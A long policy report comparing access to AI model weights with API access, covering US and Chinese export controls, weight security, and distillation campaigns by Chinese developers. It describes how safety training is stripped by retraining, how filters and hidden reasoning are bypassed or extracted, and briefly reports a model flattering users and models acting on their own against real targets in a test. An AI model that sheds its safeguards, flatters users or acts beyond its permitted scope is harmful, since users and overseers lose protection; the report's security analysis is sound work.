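Trade secret law protects valuable information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer that hands out copies of its weights carelessly could lose the right to sue over misuse. A developer can share weights under a strict contract and keep this protection, but it then has more copies to guard. A lawsuit is also little help once a copy has reached a country whose courts won't cooperate.

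That leaves the developer's own security: limits on which employees can reach the weights, encrypted storage, and monitoring of the data that leaves its servers. The January 2025 rule would have done little to protect weights inside the United States from theft. Thieves would have ignored the license requirement, and the security standards were conditions for permission to store weights or run approved data centers abroad. A developer that kept its weights in its own data center in Virginia would not have had to meet them. Removing 4E091 mattered more to companies that want to share their weights with someone abroad, since the decision is now mostly theirs.

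### China's draft

A month before BIS removed its weight control, China proposed controls that also leave API access open. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. The draft has 40 new entries, 23 of them in AI, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The ministries would prohibit 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. Companies could not export prohibited technologies and would need a license for restricted ones, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026).

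The prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. It also includes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) that serve national defense, core government work or critical information infrastructure. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft also targets top-ranked foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. The Chinese ministries look at a model's data, use and ranking, whereas BIS had relied on a count of training operations.

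Beijing's proposal covers deploying models overseas if they contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If so, a Chinese developer would need a license to install a restricted model on servers in Brazil, but not to serve Brazilian customers from servers in China. BIS's rule had been looser on overseas deployment, since an American developer could have used its own secure data center in Brazil without applying for a license.

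The two governments also differ on open-weight models. AsiaOne reports that China's draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. That suggests a developer might need some form of permission before publishing a restricted model for the first time, whereas BIS required none.

The commerce ministry called the revision routine and not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The new list was still a draft on October 29, when EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) appeared. But companies already had to register some transfers in advance, a requirement that took effect the day the ministries published the draft.

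## What can someone do with the weights that they cannot do through an API?

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of a document from the company. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with filters that blocked dangerous requests. It offered Mythos 5 by invitation only, without the filters against hacking. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have had Mythos 5 too.

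An API customer can't make that switch, because the provider decides which safeguards surround the model.

| | With a copy of the weights | Through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Any kind the holder can afford | Only what the provider offers |
| Safeguards | The holder can remove them | The user can try to get around them |
| Records | Only those the holder keeps | The provider can log every request |
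| Cost and volume | Chips and electricity, with no limit except the hardware | A price for each use, and limits on the number of requests |
| Study of the internals | The holder can inspect and change every number | The user sees the answers |
| Resale | The holder can sell copies or access | The user can resell access until the provider notices |
| Duration | As long as any copy survives | Until the provider closes the account or withdraws the model |

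### What a copy allows

Developers of closed models usually train them to refuse dangerous requests and use separate programs to screen prompts and answers. Someone with the weights can run the model without the screening programs, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. One experiment cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing.

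API users can also get past safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks. But the provider may notice and fix the weakness, while someone who has the weights can keep using a copy without the fix.

A private copy also lets its holder repeat a request as often as the hardware allows, without anyone else seeing. This matters for tasks that a model usually fails. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) estimates that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. Someone searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts in private, whereas an API provider could see one account trying the same thing hundreds of times. For occasional use, though, an API is usually much cheaper, because the provider shares its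 chips among many customers.

Researchers who have the weights can trace which parts of a model produce an answer. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, let independent safety researchers study a model close to the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. An adversary could also study weights to develop a competing system, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. API customers see much less. Anthropic, for example, gives them only a summary of the model's reasoning by default, partly to hinder distillation.

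A developer cannot recall model weights once people have downloaded them, as Casper and colleagues show with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. People who have the weights also share altered copies. They have retrained thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards, and modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

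A stolen model loses its advantage as open-weight models catch up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates of six to 12 months. If that gap holds, thieves who took a leading model would have capabilities that no downloadable model could match for perhaps a year. They could still do serious damage in that time, especially if the model can find software flaws faster than defenders fix them.

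### What the provider keeps

A provider that sells only API access has several ways to limit misuse:

- It can filter prompts and answers. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on both in real time to block requests such as writing malware, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- It can keep records. Anthropic is moving toward storing 30 days of data for its most capable models, because an attacker may send many requests that look harmless one at a time.
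- It can identify people who misuse the model and close their accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 through August 2026, and the company gives the groups behind them labels so that it can track them.
- It can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did within hours of the June 2026 order.

A provider's controls on remote use can fail. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors who gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges without the filters (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the company from logging what they would have flagged. But Anthropic still had transcripts, and when it searched them afterwards,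 it found no evidence of worrying misuse. It would have had no transcripts to search if someone had been running a stolen copy of the model.

Also in April 2026, contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and got a key to Anthropic's API. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview, an advanced model Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never had the weights.

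Working filters also let some controlled information through. The Law Reform Institute asked public models from four American developers straightforward questions about military equipment. Every model produced information that probably falls under US arms export rules in at least one category, Just Security reports. A foreign user can therefore get some dangerous help without the weights or a jailbreak.

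### How far people can alter an open-weight model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tested how dangerous the model could become. They imagined attackers who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They retrained the model through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

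They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests held up. For biology, they then trained it on specialist material and taught it to make better use of a web browser. For hacking, they used 264 practice puzzles from security competitions.

The retraining made a large difference in biology. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat a human expert baseline of about 20 percent. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and using the browser, so retraining mainly gave access to knowledge already in the model or on the web.

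The hacking scores rose only slightly, within the margin of error. No version of the model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so the attackers had no refusals to remove.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the altered model with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that did not refuse biology questions. They used this version to estimate what an attacker might get from o3 by evading its safeguards. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, the two models scored about the same on average.

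On these tests, an attacker gained about as much from having the weaker model's weights as from successfully misusing the stronger model through an API. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the company's "High" risk level even after this retraining, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The study may understate the danger, because the researchers used fairly simple tools and small training sets, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for real attacks.

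Newer models are much better at hacking. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without their normal safeguards. In ten of the runs, a model took action on its own against real targets, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Someone who stole a model like that would start with a model far better at hacking than the one the attackers had in OpenAI's study.

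Developers can also limit what a model learns in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on ordinary data and others of the same size on data without most of the text related to biological threats. Their simplest filter removed any document with two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. A more selective version, which used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents, took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

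The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining on 300 million tokens (pieces of text). Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. The filtering did not visibly reduce the models' other abilities.

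But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or let them look up. Another safeguard helped with this, but none of the defenses withstood someone both retraining the model and letting it look up information. The models were also small, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the four-choice biology questions correctly, when guessing would have gotten a quarter right.

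OpenAI had less success with a milder approach. It roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, and the model was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without the cut. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work best when it removes whole fields of science. Filtering is less promising for hacking, because the same knowledge helps people defend their systems.

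Filtering dangerous material out of the training data reduces the added risk from someone having the weights, because removing the model's safeguards then exposes less dangerous knowledge. A developer that expects to keep its weights private has less reason to filter, since scientists will pay for a model trained on biology and the developer can screen their requests. A stolen closed model might therefore contain dangerous knowledge that a carefully filtered open-weight model lacks.

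For now, a determined person with the weights can defeat the safeguards on most open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against the range of changes such a person can make, and it calls for developers to test a maliciously retrained version of the model before every release.

### Retraining through an API

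Some providers let customers retrain a closed model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private version on them, and the customer uses that version through the API.

Some API services give customers part of the control they would have if they held the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers used such a service to remove a closed model's safety training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that another attack worked on both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, and argues that restricting open-weight models does not address the more fundamental weakness.

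Retraining can weaken a model's trained refusals whether it is done through an API or directly on the weights, but a provider that offers it through an API keeps its other controls. The provider can inspect the uploaded examples, keep its filters running on the retrained version, and delete that version if the customer misuses it. It can also stop offering retraining for its most dangerous models while still selling ordinary access. Once the weights are public, removing the safeguards is far easier and nobody can reverse it.

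### Copies in a customer's cloud account

Companies that handle sensitive data often want a model inside their own cloud account. In many cases they get only a private connection to it. The cloud company holds the weights on machines that the customer can't inspect, and the customer gets no copy. With this setup, the developer may see few or none of the customer's prompts, which makes misuse harder for it to spot.

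A developer takes a bigger risk if it puts the weights on machines that the customer controls, regardless of whose name is on the account. The customer's administrators might copy them, unless the weights stay encrypted everywhere except in a protected part of the chip. The developer might also be unable to shut the model down if the machines are cut off from the internet.

Hosting a model with cloud companies also gives more people a chance to steal its weights. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic had committed to protecting its weights from corporate spies at the companies that host them, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but probably could not do so.

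### Moving a model and running it

A one-terabyte file of a trillion weights is 8 trillion bits, so a connection that carries a billion bits a second can transfer it in about 2.2 hours.

Running the model is harder, because the chips must hold all the weights in their own memory to work at a useful speed. Nvidia's standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 13 H100s to hold the weights. Running the model takes more, because the chips also need room for the text they are processing.

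An ordinary computer could keep the file on a drive and read it from there. A fast drive reads about 5 gigabytes a second, so if the model uses all its weights for every token, each token takes 200 seconds. An answer of 500 tokens, or a few hundred words, would take almost 28 hours. Thirteen H100s can read about 43 terabytes a second from their combined memory, enough to produce the same answer in about 12 seconds if the chips share the work perfectly. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which makes both kinds of machine faster.

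| | A 1990s encryption program | A model with a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 3 megabytes | 1 terabyte |
| Time to transfer | 14 minutes by 28.8-kilobit modem | 2.2 hours on a one-gigabit line |
| Hardware to run it | A home computer | At least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each |

A stolen model is therefore of little use to someone without chips, which was never true of encryption software. Needing thirteen chips would not stop a company or a government, and thirteen is far fewer than the roughly 760 H100s that reach the limit in the November 2026 rule on rented chips. Smaller models need even fewer. A model with 120 billion weights at half a byte each takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on one H100. Thieves with a few dozen chips could use a stolen model for their own hacking, though they couldn't serve millions of customers with it.

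### How well developers guard the weights

A report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND defined five levels of security for model weights. It identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A talk titled *Security* describes level 1 as enough to stop amateurs and level 3 as meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. Level 5 is for a developer that a government has made a priority target.

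On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic disputed how the report described the reviews and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report. Still, the rating is close to other outside estimates. The talk puts most leading developers between levels 2 and 3, and the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly level 3.

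Anthropic has also said that its security standard does not cover every attacker. When it introduced the current standard in May 2025, it described the measures as protection against attackers other than governments. That month it also changed its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard, having previously excluded only those working for a state. In August 2026 it said that the standard still did not cover government hackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no leading developer could reliably stop them.

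Anthropic's protections include approval by two people before anyone gets access to the weights, physical security keys, and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. BIS's security standards of January 2025 also include such limits. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

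To strengthen their security further, OpenAI and Anthropic would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over their suppliers and restrict what employees can see, according to Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow the development of new models.

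Anthropic expects the weights to become harder to protect, partly because it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. It also expects attackers to have more reason to steal them, because stricter customer checks and defenses against distillation make it harder to get unrestricted use of a model through the API.

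## How much of a model can be copied through its API?

API customers can copy some of a model's skills through distillation, which means training another model (the student) on the answers of the first (the teacher). AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. American developers object when foreign competitors distill their models without permission.

### How distillation works

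The process has three main steps, and often a fourth:

1. The student's developer collects prompts that exercise the skills it wants, such as programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, usually throwing out bad ones, such as code that doesn't run.
3. It trains the student to predict the teacher's answers. For each token, the training adjusts the student's weights slightly so that the teacher's choice becomes more likely.
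4. It may then give the student reinforcement learning on new tasks. The teacher can help here too, by grading the student's attempts.

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is especially useful for training other models. A model trained only on the final answers to hard problems learns little about how to reach them. American developers therefore hide the full reasoning from customers, and much of the recent conflict is about attempts to get it.

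### Recovering the weights themselves

A distilled student model has its own weights, which differ from the teacher's and are often arranged in a different architecture. Working out the teacher's actual weights from its answers is much harder than distilling a student.

Very simple models can be copied through their APIs. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the idea to Tramèr and colleagues, who showed in 2016 that a moderate number of queries was enough to closely reproduce small models such as decision trees. For example, if a model only multiplies each of ten inputs by its own weight and adds up the results, ten well-chosen queries give ten equations, enough to solve for every weight.

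*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes an attack that copies the last layer of some commercial language models through their APIs. This layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The internal list is much shorter than the list of scores, which limits how many scores can vary independently. By collecting enough scores, the researchers worked out the length of the internal list and then the last layer itself, apart from a scrambling that doesn't affect the model's answers. This cost less than $20 for each of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

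The last layer holds a small share of a large model's weights. In a trillion-weight model with an internal list of 16,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, it has 3.2 billion weights, or about 0.3 percent of the total. The method works because this layer is a plain multiplication, and it doesn't work on the more complicated earlier layers. The distillation campaigns that developers disclosed in 2026 targeted answers and reasoning, and none of the disclosures describes anyone recovering weights. Even so, according to the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department will probably argue that the risk of distillation makes API access equivalent to releasing the model.

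### Why encryption had no counterpart

People in the 1990s couldn't copy an encryption program by studying its output. Well-encrypted data look like random noise to anyone without the key, so an eavesdropper learns nothing about how to build the program.

Foreign programmers rarely needed to copy American encryption products, because most of the algorithms were public. The US government had published its standard cipher, DES, in 1977. A foreign programmer with a good textbook could write a program that encrypted exactly as well as an American one, whereas a distilled model usually performs worse than the model it was trained to imitate.

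RC4, a cipher that Netscape's browsers used, was an exception. RSA Data Security kept it secret until September 1994, when someone anonymously posted source code for it to a mailing list. That person had probably taken apart a copy of the software, and copies were what the export rules controlled.

### How much a student gains

A student, meaning a model trained on another model's answers, can sometimes get most of its teacher's score on a test. *DeepSeek-R1*, published by DeepSeek in January 2025, describes several smaller open-weight models trained on about 800,000 answers, mostly from the company's R1 model. On the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8 percent. A student with 32 billion weights, about a twentieth as many as R1, scored 72.6 percent. Students with 7 billion and 1.5 billion weights scored 55.5 and 28.9 percent, so the scores also depended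 heavily on the student's own capability.

The quality of the answers can matter more than their number. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini, and picked 1,000 that were difficult and varied. Training on those 1,000 raised a 32-billion-weight model's score on the same contest from 26.7 to 50 percent. Training on all 59,000 raised it to 53.3 percent, one more problem out of 30. Training on 1,000 chosen at random raised it to only 36.7 percent.

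More recent experiments show how much the gain depends on the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on reasoning from three commercial models.

| Training | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
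| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Some of the very large gain on the easier problems probably came from the model learning how to set out an answer. Meta, which made the model, reported a score of about 78 percent on GSM8K for its own instruction-trained version. On the harder problems, training on the reasoning added at most five percentage points over training on final answers alone. Training on a summary of the reasoning also helped, but less than training on the full version.

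These tests use small students and mathematics problems with a single right answer, so they don't show how much a nearly frontier-level student gains at tasks such as running a long software project. The developers' own research suggests that the gain can be large. In its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic found that distillation can significantly improve coding, reasoning and the use of software tools with fewer exchanges than its competitors have collected. The teacher's safeguards don't carry over to the student, and Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even if the exchanges contain little about those subjects.

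### The accusations

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In a memo to a House committee in February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and of using new methods to hide those efforts, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

The same week, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. It attributed most such attempts to private companies or researchers seeking a competitive advantage but named no suspects, according to TechBriefly's *Google Gemini targeted by massive distillation attack to clone AI logic* (2026).

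In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the developers mainly wanted to copy Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and using tools. It said DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and write censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions.

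Individual prompts could look harmless, but Anthropic noticed the campaigns because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. It linked the accounts to companies through IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases information from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

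In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported. By September it had raised its count for Alibaba and was accusing seven Chinese developers, five of them with figures:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What the developer did |
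|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected reasoning to train its Qwen models, mainly for software engineering and long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Collected reasoning, and answered some of its own customers with Claude |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Much the same as Moonshot |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected and cleaned up reasoning, and sought hacking skills |
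| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations and coding sessions to Claude |

The other two were SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which set up a shell company to resell access to American models, apparently to collect customers' conversations with them.

These totals overstate the number of training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it already had, and Alibaba also used Claude to help with its own AI research. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days while its customers thought they were using its Kimi model. One of those customers, who Anthropic believes was affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on a person in Chengdu, unknowingly sending it to an American company.

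On September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations in a joint advisory. They named six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not named, and said distillation was the core of these companies' AI development. They also said the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 30, describes an operation that began in early July and manipulated the company's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning. The operators did this without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

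### Replies and doubts

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) in June. That article quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used technique and said Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress. Tian is a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later.

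China's commerce ministry rejected the agencies' claims on September 9. It said they had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because it is in the logs of American companies that compete with the accused. Johnson noted that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot (*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, 2026). In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot distilled its Kimi K3 model from OpenAI's models (Constantin, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

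Some details in the agencies' account are also questionable. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released before August 2025. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. They also wrote that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 for Kimi K3, but Anthropic reported only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt by Zhipu on Fable.

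The basic accusation is still plausible, since several American developers have reported similar activity and Anthropic's account is detailed. It is much less clear how far Chinese models depend on distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't measure this. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek are fewer than a fifth of the answers DeepSeek used to train its small distilled R1 models, but the 12 million Anthropic reported for July far exceed that number of answers.

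### What a campaign might cost

MiniMax's 13 million exchanges give a rough idea of the cost. Coding tools send long files with each request, so suppose the average exchange had 10,000 tokens of prompt and 2,000 tokens of answer. Suppose also that prompts cost $3 per million tokens, answers cost $15 per million tokens, and an H100 chip costs $2 an hour. The student has a trillion weights, and its chips run at 40 percent of top speed, as in the earlier example of a model that reaches 10^26 operations.

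| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 130 billion tokens | $390,000 |
| Answers | 26 billion tokens | $390,000 |
| Training the student once on all of it | 9.4 × 10^23 operations, or 650,000 chip-hours | $1.3 million |
| **Total for distillation** | | **About $2.1 million** |
| Training a model from scratch | 10^26 operations, or 69 million chip-hours | $139 million |

Distillation would cost about 1.5 percent as much as the large training run, or about 7.5 percent if the exchanges were five times as long. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments. The $2.1 million would also only cover improving an existing model, so MiniMax would also have had to train a capable student model or start from an open-weight one.

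The agencies called DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. At the same prices, or six cents an exchange, even 15 million exchanges would have added only $900,000. The stronger objection is that the data would have cost far more to produce without the American models.

Anthropic argues that distillation undermines US chip controls by giving Chinese developers another way to catch up, but that the controls still help because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The example gives some support to both points. Its 650,000 chip-hours equal about four weeks on 1,000 H100s, which is much less than a frontier training run but far more than a hobbyist could afford.

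### Countermeasures and their limits

Developers look for suspicious patterns across accounts and ban the accounts involved. OpenAI has banned thousands to tens of thousands a week in 2026 for distillation, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a Chinese news brief. But new accounts replace the banned ones. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation mixed with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind the accounts so it can act against them all at once, and it requires some suspicious users to verify their identity.

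Account checks do little to stop a developer from buying transcripts from someone else. The original user may have been a real customer with an ordinary task who didn't know a reseller was keeping a copy. Martindale considers these purchases harder to stop than direct attacks (*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

Hiding a model's reasoning can make its answers less useful for training another model. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine defense settings on three kinds of task. Removing the reasoning on a mathematics test was the only one of the 27 combinations that substantially hurt the model trained on the answers, cutting the measured effectiveness of distillation by more than half. The same defense did little on the other two tests.

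Hidden reasoning can still leak. Moonshot and DeepSeek both got Claude to write out reasoning that Anthropic had concealed, and Anthropic has since added protections. OpenAI described its own protections in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on November 20. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reported that in OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objected that paying customers need to see the reasoning too, because it is often the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong.

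A distiller may not need the exact reasoning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defenses look effective right after distillation but fail once the student gets further reinforcement learning. Using data that current APIs readily provide, they improved a student's reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden text. But OpenAI found that students learned coding and defensive security better from exact reasoning than from summaries, even after some reinforcement learning, so hiding the exact reasoning may still make some skills harder to copy.

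The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) shows that training on rewritten reasoning can make even fairly capable students worse. But the provider has to catch most of the distiller's requests. In *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), altering up to half of the answers had little effect on students' scores, which fell sharply only at 75 percent or more. A customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would also get altered answers.

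Strong safeguards on one model can push distillers toward another. Zhipu tried to distill hacking skills from Fable but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards hindered it. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts on its restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

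Governments have mostly issued warnings so far. In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said distillation lets foreign developers release products that seem comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reports. The September advisory recommends that American companies share information about distillation campaigns, since a distiller can spread its requests across several providers. It imposes no penalties on the companies it names. China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

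## Does the law treat remote use as an export?

OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they sell advanced AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) described the sales as exposing a gap in US export controls. The gap exists because the controls apply to items, and a company that answers prompts on its own servers keeps the item.

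The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the view, long before there were chatbots, that remote use of hosted software and rented computers was not an export. The department departed from that view in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models. In November, BIS restricted one form of remote use, the rental of large numbers of advanced chips, by controlling the chips.

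### BIS's advice to cloud companies

BIS answers companies' questions about the EAR in letters called advisory opinions. In January 2009 it concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS similarly reasoned that a company that let foreigners use software on its American server was not exporting the software, as long as they couldn't download it and didn't receive any code, license key or controlled technology.

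Suppose an engineer in Shanghai wants to use an American company's engineering software, which requires a license for export to China. The company would need a license to e-mail the program to the engineer or offer it as a download. It would not need one to let the engineer run the program remotely on a server in Oregon and see the results, unless the results contained controlled technology.

AI companies export apps and also provide remote access to models. A foreigner who installs a chatbot's phone app receives a copy of the app, so the company has exported it. The app is a small program that sends prompts and displays answers, while the model stays on the company's servers.

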